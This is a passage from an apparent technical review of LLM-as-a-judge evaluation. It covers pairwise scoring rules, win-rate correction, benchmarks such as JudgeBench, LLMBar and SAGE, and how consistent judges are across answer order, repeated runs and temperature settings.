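Pairwise benchmarks differ in how they score a verdict that changes with the order of the answers. Tan and colleagues test each pair in both orders and give the judge credit if it picks the correct answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that picks at random each time therefore scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, and one that always picks the first answer scores 0%. Under the Vanilla prompt, Mistral-7B nearly always chose the first answer and scored 7.4%.

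Other papers score JudgeBench more leniently. Li and colleagues count one verdict per pair, with the answers shown in a randomly chosen order. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) averages the judge's stated probabilities over both orders and picks the answer with the higher average.

| Scoring rule | Coin-tossing judge | Judge that always picks the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in both orders | 25% | 0% |
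| One random order | 50% | about 50% |
| Average of both orders | 50% | about 50% |

The choice of rule can change a score by many points. One of the fine-tuned Skywork judges scored 57.4% under the strict rule and contradicted itself on 18.3% of pairs. Whenever it contradicted itself, it was right in one of the two orders, so its accuracy averaged over the two orders was 57.4 + 18.3/2, or about 66.6%. Scores from different papers on the same 350 pairs therefore can't be compared without knowing which rule each paper used.

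### Accuracy on pairs and accuracy in ranking systems

Someone who uses a judge to compare two systems needs the right overall winner, and individual errors may cancel out. Suppose system A really gives the better answer to 60% of questions, and the judge is right 70% of the time whichever system is better. A's observed win rate is

0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.54.

This understates A's lead, but with 1,000 questions the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the judge will almost certainly rank A first. If A is better on 55% of questions and a judge is 90% accurate, but all its errors go against A, then A's observed win rate is 45%, and the more accurate judge wrongly ranks A second.

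With reward models too, the one that agrees with people more often on single pairs can in practice be worse at ranking whole systems. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compares reward models on both tasks. On English prompts, InternLM2-7B-Reward matched human preference on 63.4% of pairs and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on 58.4%. But the Skywork model's ranking of the systems was closer to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.95 against 0.84 for the InternLM2 model.

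How well a benchmark score predicts performance also depends on how the model is used. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on its benchmark, a harder successor to RewardBench, strongly predicts how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. High accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for good results in reinforcement learning, which also depended on the details of the training set-up.

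### Correcting a win rate

If one knows how often a judge errs in each direction, one can estimate the true win rate from the observed one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out the method for answers that a judge marks correct or incorrect, and it works the same way for two systems. Let θ be the share of questions on which A is truly better, *q*<sub>1</sub> the share of A's true wins that the judge recognises, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the share of B's. The judge reports a win for A when it recognises a true win for A or misses a true win for B, so the observed rate is

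*p* = θ*q*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (*q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1).

With *q*<sub>1</sub> = 0.85 and *q*<sub>0</sub> = 0.75, an observed win rate of 60% corresponds to a corrected win rate of (0.60 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.35/0.60, or about 58%.

The correction is small here but can be large elsewhere. In one of the paper's examples, a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so a system that never answers correctly would still score 30%. This judge overstates true accuracy when it is below 75% and understates it when it is above.

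The corrected figure is also less certain than the observed one. The correction divides by Youden's J, which is 0.60 here, and this multiplies the sampling error by 1.67. The two recognition rates are also estimates, which adds further error. If the observed 60% comes from 1,000 questions and each recognition rate comes from 100 pairs with human labels, the standard error of the corrected win rate is about 5 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 48% to 69%. This interval includes 50%, so the two systems might be equal, even though the observed 60% looked like a clear win. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels, so collecting more labels would reduce it more than judging more answers.

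The method also needs recognition rates that fit the systems under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of rates for several models without justification. Suppose two models both answer 60% of questions correctly, and the judge passes 85% of the correct answers from each. It passes 25% of the first model's wrong answers but 35% of the second's, which are more persuasive. The observed scores are 61% and 65%. If an evaluator corrects both with the same average rates, they become 56% and 64%. The correction nearly doubles the gap, even though the models are equally accurate. When two models are close, even a modest remaining bias can lead an evaluator to confidently pick the wrong winner.

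### LLMBar and JudgeBench

MT-Bench mostly tests whether a judge shares human tastes. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a more objective test made up of 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. Some of the wrong answers respond to a similar but different instruction, so they can be well written and still miss the request. Judges differed clearly in performance on LLMBar, contrary to what earlier benchmarks suggested, and even the best combinations of model and prompt had a lot of room for improvement.

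Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from pairs of answers in which the wrong one contains a factual or logical error. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times, kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Since the same model wrote both, the answers are similar in style, and their average lengths are almost identical, at 562 and 561 tokens, so surface features give a judge little help.

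The paper compares GPT-4o as a direct judge, under the Vanilla prompt, with GPT-4o under the Arena-Hard prompt, where it writes its own answer and an analysis first. These are the shares of pairs it judged correctly in both orders:

| Category | Pairs | Vanilla | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 44.2% | 50.7% |
| Reasoning | 98 | 48.0% | 54.1% |
| Mathematics | 56 | 66.1% | 75.0% |
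| Coding | 42 | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| All | 350 | 50.9% | 56.6% |

The two prompts differ by 20 pairs overall, and the direct judge leads by one pair in coding. With either prompt, GPT-4o was wrong or inconsistent on more than 40% of the benchmark.

Tan and colleagues describe the Vanilla result as no better than random guessing. That is true only if the guesser keeps its choice when the answers swap places, for example because it has a preference unrelated to correctness. A coin-tossing judge would score 25%. We can't tell from the score alone whether the 50.9% came from a consistent judge with no idea which answer is right, or from one that often recognises the right answer but is easily swayed by the order.

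The pairs are also unusually hard for GPT-4o because they come from questions it answers inconsistently. On a second set built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score as an Arena-Hard judge dropped from 64.3% to 44.8%. GPT-4o also did slightly worse on the second set than on the first, so Claude's pairs are probably harder in general, and judging its own mistakes probably explains only part of Claude's drop.

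### Newer models without reasoning

Subramanian ran the most recent clean test of direct judging. His prompt told each model to return only a winner and then a probability, with no explanation. He tested three general models with reasoning switched off: Qwen3.5-4B (a small open model), Claude Haiku 5.5 (a cheap commercial model), and GPT-5.6. The table gives their accuracy in percent, averaged over both answer orders on the tests that use pairs.

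| Test | Items | Chance | Qwen3.5-4B | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human preferences | 313 | 50 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 50 | 67.3 | 74.2 | 87.8 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 50 | 65.6 | 70.1 | 84.4 |
| RM-Bench | 1,350 | 50 | 76.2 | 80.7 | 88.4 |
| RewardBench 2, best of four | 300 | 25 | 72.3 | 76.2 | 82.7 |

The three models score within two points of each other on MT-Bench. All of them are already in the 81% to 89% range where human disagreement limits scores, so the benchmark no longer separates weak judges from strong ones. The same models are 19 points apart on JudgeBench, 20 on LLMBar, and 12 on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle errors in differently styled answers. An evaluator who chose a judge by its agreement with human preferences would see no reason to pay for GPT-5.6, and would lose a great deal of accuracy on questions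 with a right answer.

GPT-5.6's 84.4% on JudgeBench is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 50.9%, because GPT-4o had to be right in both answer orders, while GPT-5.6's judgments were averaged over the two orders. But GPT-5.6 changed its verdict with the order on only 9.7% of pairs. Even if averaging made all of those count as correct, it would have been right in both orders on about 75% of pairs, so direct judging has clearly improved since 2024. Haiku 5.5 changed its verdict on 29.3% of pairs, and its score under the stricter both-orders rule could be anywhere from 41% to 70%.

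Li and colleagues report a similar pattern for four other direct judges, which gave a verdict and probabilities but no rationale. Each pair appeared in only one order.

| Judge | RewardBench (1,500 pairs) | JudgeBench (350 pairs) | HaluEval (3,000 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1 | 64.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.9 | 71.7 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.5 | 66.9 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.1 | 77.4 | 84.7 |

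GPT-6 with light reasoning scored 92.5% on RewardBench, at most five points above any of these direct judges. On JudgeBench it scored 93.1%, 16 to 29 points above them. The models differ, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone, but it shows that scores on RewardBench, the easier benchmark, predict little about scores on JudgeBench. The strongest general models in the two papers, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, ran only with reasoning on, so their accuracy as direct judges is unknown.

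### Verdicts to read off and verdicts to work out

Li and colleagues attribute such gaps to what the judge has to do. A judge can reach some verdicts just by reading the text, such as whether a reply refuses a harmful request or whether a passage supports a claim. Other verdicts require working something out, such as whether a proof is valid or what a program prints.

The evidence comes mainly from JEV, which writes no reasoning but is not a general model. JEV came within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, refusals and claims with supporting evidence. It trailed by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. The gap depended more on the task than the subject. Both models were right at least 99% of the time on code with visible bugs, but JEV was 21 points behind on competition problems where the judge has to trace what the code does.

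General direct judges probably have a similar boundary, since they also reach a verdict without writing out their reasoning. Their high scores on RewardBench and much lower scores on JudgeBench, reported above, fit this. But GPT-5.6's 84.4% on JudgeBench shows that a strong model can work out a good deal before its first token.

Subramanian tested pointwise scoring by having models rate 300 answers from 1 to 6 and comparing the ratings with human ratings of helpfulness. Every general model, from Haiku 5.5 without reasoning to Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, reached a rank correlation of only 0.43 or 0.44. Noise in the human ratings would limit every judge equally and may account for most of this limit. Several specially trained decision models did better, up to 0.50, which suggests that noise is not the full explanation, but their confidence intervals overlap with those of the general models.

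In a second pointwise test, judges picked the best of sixteen answers by scoring each separately from 1 to 100. On 180 questions with a single right answer, GPT-5.6's top choice was correct 74.4% of the time and Haiku 5.5's 75.7%. GPT-5.6 had led Haiku 5.5 by 14 points when comparing pairs on JudgeBench, but it had no lead here. The two tests also used different questions, so this doesn't prove that pointwise scoring caused the change, but a judge's pairwise accuracy is a poor guide to how well it picks one answer from many.

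### When the judge lacks the information

Sometimes a judge is not shown enough text to determine the right verdict. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then replied that they did not allow an estimate. The reply was fluent and suitably cautious, and a judge that saw only the reply found no error in three separate runs. When shown the passages, the same judge noticed that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

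Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on a benchmark of claims, with and without each claim's source. Balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, barely above guessing, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the source easily beat the best one without it, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The judges can describe the errors they find, so this is not a pure test of direct judging, but changing the output format would not give a judge the missing passage.

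Li and colleagues found the same weakness in a true direct judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which they had decide whether longer texts contained made-up content. It matched 69.0% of the human labels on summaries when given the original document. On general replies with no source, it matched 54.0%, although the probability it gave its own verdicts averaged 0.94. The two sets contain different kinds of text, so the missing source may not explain the whole difference.

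### Judging agents that use tools

Language models increasingly work as agents that call software tools, and a judge may have to decide whether their planned calls are correct. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,808 tool-calling tasks in 15 business fields. Each task has a known correct sequence of calls and comes in easy, medium and hard wordings, the hard one leaving more of the user's intention unstated. Six judges, from a 20-billion-parameter open model to GPT-5.4, marked plans that other models produced.

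Each judge scored a plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four things: the choice of tools, their arguments, the order of the calls, and whether the plan covers the whole request. A program scored the same four things by comparing the plan with the correct sequence of calls. Alignment is 1 minus the distance between the judge's score and the program's, averaged over the four things. On hard tasks, all six judges had an alignment between 77% and 82% without access to the correct sequence.

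Alignment measures how close a judge's scores are to the program's, so an alignment of about 80% does not mean that four out of five verdicts were right. Suppose the program gives a plan 1 for tools, 0.75 for arguments, 0.5 for order and 1 for coverage. A judge that gives full marks for everything has an alignment of (1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 1)/4, or 81%, even though it missed the faults in arguments and order. A judge that always answers 0.5 can never score below 50%. This partial credit may partly explain why very different judges have similar alignment scores.

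The reference program also has weaknesses. It compares the order of calls position by position, so a four-call plan loses half its marks for order if it swaps two calls that could run in either order. A judge that correctly accepts the plan then gets a lower alignment score. But when Verma and colleagues compared the program with human reviewers on 120 hard tasks, the two agreed on 92.7% of the individual scores, which suggests that such cases are a minority.

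Showing the judges the correct sequence raised alignment for most of them, but lowered it by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper suggests that these two may have relied too heavily on the reference and marked down acceptable departures from it. Even with the correct sequence, the judges agreed only moderately with each other (kappa of about 0.42). All of them wrote a one-sentence justification for each score, and some are reasoning models, so the benchmark doesn't isolate direct judging. Step-by-step reasoning added at most 0.3 points in the paper's comparisons.

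## How consistent direct judges are

Measuring accuracy takes reference labels, which cost money and can be wrong. Measuring consistency takes none. The evaluator asks the judge related questions and checks whether its verdicts fit together, which can mean four different things:

| Kind | What the evaluator does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat consistency | Sends the same prompt again | The verdict changes |
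| Order consistency | Swaps the two answers | The judge no longer prefers the same answer |
| Transitivity | Compares three or more answers in pairs | The judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Agreement between scores and choices | Has the judge score two answers separately, then choose between them | The answer with the higher score loses |

A judge can pass one consistency check and fail another. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer has perfect repeat consistency but no order consistency. Pointwise judges pass two of the checks automatically, because a single answer has no order to swap and numerical scores always form a ranking. They are inconsistent only when the same answer gets a different score when judged again, or when the scores disagree with the judge's pairwise choices.

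Position bias, a steady preference for one slot, is narrower than order inconsistency. If a judge picks the first slot in both orders on 15% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 5%, its verdicts are inconsistent on 20% of pairs and it favours the first slot overall. If the split were 10% and 10%, its verdicts would be inconsistent just as often, but it would have no overall position bias.

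Judges that change their verdicts about equally often when the answers are reordered can differ widely in position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 general models at temperature 0, with built-in reasoning switched off or kept low where the models allowed it. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict with the order on 18.9% of pairs, and MiniMax M2.7 did so on 18.1%. But Qwen's position bias was 0.192 on the paper's scale, the highest of all 21 models, while MiniMax's was 0.020.

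### A consistent judge can be wrong

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a judge that scores answers by word count and always picks the longer one would pass all four checks. It gives the same verdict every time, even when the answers are swapped. Its choices are transitive, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. Its scores also match its choices. But it would get every pair wrong on a test set where the wrong answers are padded to be longer than the right ones.

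A judge can repeat its verdicts reliably and still judge poorly, as Qwen 3 8B did. Its repeat reliability on MT-Bench was 0.992 out of 1, the best of the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency. It was also the best on JudgeBench, at 0.979, but swapping the answers changed its verdict on 36.7% of pairs. Its agreement with the correct labels, measured by kappa, was only 0.289, third from last among the 21 models.

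*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) varies the judge used in the Arena-Hard benchmark. GPT-4.1 gave the same outcome in all 17 of its runs on about a quarter of the prompts, but the paper notes that this does not establish that those outcomes are correct.

### Whether contradictions prove errors

If a judge prefers A when A comes first and B when B comes first, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* extends this idea to whole sets of verdicts. It finds the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit some ranking, and treats that number as a lower bound on the judge's errors. The bound holds because the true ranking is one of the possible rankings, so at least that many verdicts must conflict with it.

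This assumes that there is a true ranking, with ties allowed. Correctness labels always form one, since the right answers tie with each other and rank above the wrong ones. Human preferences need not. Suppose three readers rank three answers as follows:

- Reader 1: A, B, C
- Reader 2: B, C, A
- Reader 3: C, A, B

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A judge that predicted the majority's choice on every pair would be 100% accurate against majority labels, but its verdicts would form a cycle. No ranking fits a cycle, so the method would wrongly count some of those verdicts as errors.

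Contradictions between the two orders prove an error even without this assumption, as long as the label itself stays the same when the answers swap places. The bound is also only a lower bound on errors. It is zero for the judge that always picks the longer answer, however many mistakes that judge makes.

### SAGE

The same paper introduces SAGE, which tests judges without using human labels. Its 650 questions come from RewardBench 2 and logs of real chatbot conversations, and each has six answers. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of very different strength, from Gemini-2.5-Pro down to a Llama model with one billion parameters. In the hard set, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six, so the answers differ much less.

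Six answers make 15 pairs, and the judge sees each pair in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question and 19,500 per set. Let *y*<sub>ij</sub> be the verdict when answer *i* comes first and answer *j* second. It is 1 if the judge prefers *i*, −1 if it prefers *j*, and 0 for a tie. A consistent judge always has *y*<sub>ij</sub> = −*y*<sub>ji</sub>. The first measure, intra-pair instability (IPI), is the share of pairs that break this rule:

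IPI = (1/15) Σ 1(*y*<sub>ij</sub> ≠ −*y*<sub>ji</sub>),

where 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the 15 pairs. The second measure, weak total order violation (TOV), is the minimum number of changes described above:

TOV = min<sub>O</sub> Σ 1(*y*<sub>ij</sub> ≠ *p*<sub>ij</sub>).

Here *O* runs over every possible ranking of the six answers, *p*<sub>ij</sub> is the verdict implied by *O*, and the sum covers all 30 verdicts. Both measures are then averaged over the questions.

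The table shows the percentage of pairs with order contradictions (IPI) in the main runs, where the judges explained first, and in the follow-up, where they could answer only with a label for A, B or a tie.

| Judge | Easy, explanation first | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explanation first | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8.7 | 9.5 | 26.9 | 26.6 |
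| Qwen3-235B | 9.8 | 10.6 | 33.1 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 | 14.2 | 39.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 12.9 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 13.3 | 19.1 | 41.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0 | 14.1 | 46.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
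| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 27.9 | 29.6 | 46.4 | 55.9 |

Every judge gave inconsistent judgments far more often on the hard set. According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro both fail on nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the paper's results show a failure rate of 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat.

When the judges gave no explanation, ten of the thirteen became less consistent on the easy set. On the hard set, seven got worse and six held steady or improved. On average, contradictions rose only slightly, from 14.7% to 16.6% on the easy set and from 41.3% to 43.6% on the hard one. Some models changed much more. On the hard set, DeepSeek-V3 improved by 12 points, while Qwen3-30B got 24 points worse. Chance is unlikely to explain these changes, because in ten repeats of the whole test, the contradiction rates of two Qwen3 judges had standard deviations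 below 0.3 points.

The paper's explanation is that weak models need to reason to stay stable and top models don't. The results fit this only loosely. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, improved by more than 8 points on the hard set, and Qwen3-4B hardly changed while the larger Qwen3-30B got much worse.

Some of the strong judges may also have used hidden reasoning in both runs. DeepSeek-R1 always reasons, and the paper doesn't mention turning off hidden reasoning in the two Gemini-2.5 models. When Norman and colleagues tried to suppress such reasoning, they set Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning budget to zero but still gave Gemini-2.5-Pro 128 tokens. The steady Gemini figures are therefore weak evidence about how consistent direct judges are.

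### What the transitivity score adds

TOV mostly counts the order contradictions that IPI already measures, rather than failures of transitivity. In any ranking, if *i* beats *j* then *j* loses to *i*, so each contradictory pair needs at least one change. With 15 pairs per question, TOV is at least 15 times IPI. For Gemini-2.5-Pro on the hard set, with explanations, the minimum is 15 × 0.250 = 3.75 and the actual TOV is 4.08, which leaves 0.33 changes per question for cycles and other conflicts between pairs. The remainder is 0.27 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the largest is 0.86 out of 7.76, for DeepSeek-V3.1.

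A small remainder doesn't show that a judge is transitive. When a judge contradicts itself on a pair, a ranking can usually put those two answers in either order by changing one judgment, so cycles that pass through the pair may require no further changes. Llama was consistent on only 43% of hard pairs. If contradictions fell at random, all three pairs would be consistent in only 8% of triples, which leaves few cycles to detect. It would be cleaner to count cycles only among triples in which the judge was consistent on all three pairs.

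Dividing TOV by the 30 verdicts gives the minimum error rate, which on the hard set is 13.6% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 29.6% for Llama. Most of this minimum comes from order contradictions, which are errors even if the answers have no true ranking.

Judges that contradict themselves more also tend to make more errors. Across the thirteen models, IPI had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on SAGE's RewardBench 2 questions and 0.80 with the error rate on the adversarial part of LLMBar. An evaluator without labels could therefore use IPI for a first comparison of ordinary models, but the judge that always picks the longer answer would still get the best IPI of all.

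### Order or chance

IPI compares one verdict in each order, so it mixes the effect of order with random variation between runs. In a separate test of 800 pairs with 20 verdicts each, single verdicts matched the most common verdict for their pair 97% of the time. If each of the two verdicts on a pair has a 3% chance of differing from the most common one, random variation would make about 6% of pairs contradictory. That would account for most of Gemini-2.5-Pro's 7.2% on the easy set but only about a quarter of its 25.0% on the hard set. This estimate is rough because the paper doesn't name the judge in that test and random variation is probably greater on close pairs.

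Results at different temperatures also suggest that random sampling doesn't cause most contradictions. If it did, contradictions should become more common as temperature rises, but Qwen3-4B's contradiction rate on the hard set stayed between 37.8% and 37.9% at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9.

Another possible cause, which the paper calls situational preference, is that a judge applies different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. In a test of this explanation, a model wrote one set of grading criteria per question and reused it for every pair. Order contradictions fell by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%, so most of the inconsistency remained.

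### The human baseline

Twenty graduate-level annotators judged the answers to 50 questions from each set. The study gave the two orders of each pair to different annotators so that nobody could rely on memory. Their verdicts contradicted each other 14.5% of the time on the easy set and 33.2% on the hard one. These rates measure how often two people disagree, and the 33.2% is close to the 37% disagreement between people on MT-Bench when ties count. How often one person would contradict themselves is unknown, so these figures don't establish that Gemini-2.5-Pro is more consistent than a person, although its rate appears better.

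The design also affects the human TOV of 6.52 on the hard set. Order contradictions account for about 5.0 of it (15 × 0.332). The remaining 1.5 is larger than the remainder for any of the thirteen models. Pooled verdicts can form cycles even if each person's verdicts are transitive, as with the three readers above.

### Newer models

SAGE's judges date from 2024 and 2025, and the best models of early 2026 are much more consistent. Norman and colleagues measured how often a swap changed the verdict:

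| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Average of 17 judges | 9.9% | 17.3% |

The weaker judges were less consistent on JudgeBench, where one answer is right and the other wrong, but the top two were more consistent there. Finding the error gives a judge a clear reason to choose the same answer whichever comes first, while a judge that can't find it has little except the layout to go on.

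Some of these judges may have reasoned before giving a verdict, because the stored records include free-form reasoning. Subramanian's verdict-first results, given earlier, show a similar gap between strong and weak judges on JudgeBench.

### Scores against choices

SAGE also checks whether a judge's scores agree with its pairwise choices. The judge scores each answer twice, and the answer with the higher average should win the pairwise comparison. With verdict-only prompts, GPT-5-Chat's scores and choices agreed on 73.6% of easy pairs and 41.7% of hard ones. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 59.9% and 17.8%. Forbidding explanations lowered agreement for nine of the thirteen judges on the easy set but raised it for nine on the hard set.

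A rate of 17.8% is hard to explain by random disagreement, because a judge choosing at random between A, B and a tie would match its own scores a third of the time. More likely, scores tie often while pairwise choices rarely do. For example, a judge might give two good answers a 9 each but still pick one when it sees them together. The scores are then less specific than the choice, but they don't contradict it.

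In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score pairs of good answers 50 times each on a ten-point scale. The average gap within a pair was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet both models often picked a clear winner when comparing the answers directly. He calls this mismatch a paradox and concludes that forced choices can suggest differences that don't exist.

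A simpler explanation of his figures is that a judge may detect small differences more reliably when it is given both answers together. A single score varied with a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the gap between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.12. A gap of 0.36 is three times that, so it is probably a real difference in the judge's scores, but comparing one score per answer would usually miss it.

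### Asking the same question fifty times

Yagubyan's main experiment is a detailed test of repeat consistency in direct judges. The two judges had to return exactly one label, A, B or a tie, for each of 29 questions. One answer came from GPT-4o-mini and the other from GPT-4o. Each judge compared each pair 50 times at a temperature of 1. The flip rate is the share of runs that did not give the most common verdict:

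FR = 1 − max(*n*<sub>A</sub>, *n*<sub>B</sub>, *n*<sub>tie</sub>) / 50.

The flip rate averaged 13.6% across the two judges but varied widely between questions. The median was only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, and on roughly a third of the questions the judges' verdicts never changed. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight of the 29 questions. The highest was 56%, on a reasoning question where GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was a tie, which it gave in 44% of the runs.

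Two runs of a judge disagree more often than its flip rate. If a judge picks A on 80% of runs and B on 20%, its flip rate is 20%, but two of its runs disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Applying this formula to each question gives a disagreement rate of about 18% for GPT-4o-mini.

Not all of this is random variation, because Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs. A deterministic judge that always picked the answer shown first would have a flip rate near 50%. His evidence for position bias is also ambiguous. "A" won the majority on 72% of questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge, but he uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote, so the result could equally be a preference for its own answers.

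He then estimated how many runs a majority vote needs to match the 50-run majority. One run matched it 86.6% of the time, about three runs reached 90%, and eleven reached 95%. On the less stable half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 did not reach 95%. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own usual verdict. Yagubyan calls the other verdicts incorrect, but without outside labels, a minority verdict might be the right one.

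### Why temperature zero does not settle it

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should always get the same verdict, but it often doesn't. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On an ordinary machine, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider processes many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order in which the network adds its numbers. In models that send each token to a few specialized parts of the network, other users' requests can also affect which parts handle it. Results also vary with the hardware. These differences are tiny, but they can change the verdict when two options are almost equally likely.

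In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured the effect without isolating its causes. The study ran four judges ten times on identical inputs, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. Each run of the Arena-Hard test compared ten models with a fixed reference on 500 prompts, for a total of 5,000 comparisons. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, two runs disagreed on 4.9% of them. The judge changed its verdict at least once in the ten runs on only 12.5% of comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

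Consistency varied widely among the other judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a disagreement rate of 0.13% on Arena-Hard, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 9.7% on AlpacaEval. Haiku's rate may understate its inconsistency, because Ayyagari did not switch off caching, which can return a stored reply instead of a new one. Norman and colleagues switched caching off and found that about 4% of Haiku 4.5's verdicts on MT-Bench differed from its own majority verdict.

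Ayyagari's judges wrote an explanation first, so one changed word early on could lead to a different argument and a different verdict. A direct judge generates only the verdict, so it should be more stable at temperature zero. Yagubyan's verdict-only judges still had average flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9% at that setting. He attributes these flips to the provider's computing, but if the answer order still varied between runs, that could have caused some of them.

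Variation between runs also depends on the set-up. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, repeat runs with nothing changed disagreed on 2.0% to 21.2% of prompts. An evaluator who changes the prompt or the model therefore has to measure consistency across repeat runs again.

### What averaging can and cannot repair

Asking a judge the same question repeatedly shows which verdict it gives most often. If the judge picks A on 60% of runs, a majority vote over eleven runs picks A 75% of the time, and a vote over about 65 runs does so 95% of the time. Voting improves accuracy only if A is the better answer. If A is the worse answer, a single run is right 40% of the time and an eleven-run vote 25%.

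Repeating a comparison in the same order can't remove position bias. Suppose A is better, and the judge picks it on 90% of runs when it comes first but on 30% when it comes second. A hundred runs with A second will almost certainly produce a majority for B, while fifty runs in each order will give A about 60 votes out of 100. So the first extra call should swap the order. In Ayyagari's main runs, the reference answer always came first, so the ten repeats could not show whether the judge favored a position.

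Swapping the order of the answers doesn't yield a preference if a judge picks the first slot whatever the answers contain, because the two verdicts cancel out. Recording a tie then shows only that the judge failed to decide. With verdict-only prompts, Llama-3.1-8B would leave 62.5% of SAGE's hard pairs undecided in this way. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders, as described earlier, can recover a preference that the printed verdicts don't show.

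Asking several different models instead of asking one repeatedly helps a little. In SAGE, a panel of three weaker judges had a contradiction rate of 40.0% on the hard set, compared with 41.5% for its best member. A panel of three strong judges had a rate of 24.5%, compared with 25.0%. Having copies of one model debate was riskier, and raised Qwen3-4B's rate on the easy set from 12.9% to 33.4%, partly because the copies tended to accept whatever the first one confidently asserted.

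Random variation matters less when ranking whole systems, because it largely averages out over hundreds of prompts. With Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge, the top one, top three and top five models were the same in all ten of Ayyagari's runs. But with the less stable Sonnet 4.5, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

More runs still don't make a fine-grained ranking trustworthy. On Arena-Hard, Ayyagari could not reliably separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs of models in Gemini's ranking. When he removed the judge's random variation from the calculation, the number was still six, because 500 prompts are too few to tell such similar models apart. More prompts would reduce that uncertainty, but they would not correct a preference the judge shows on every prompt, in every run and in both orders, such as one for longer answers.

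## Which irrelevant features sway direct judges

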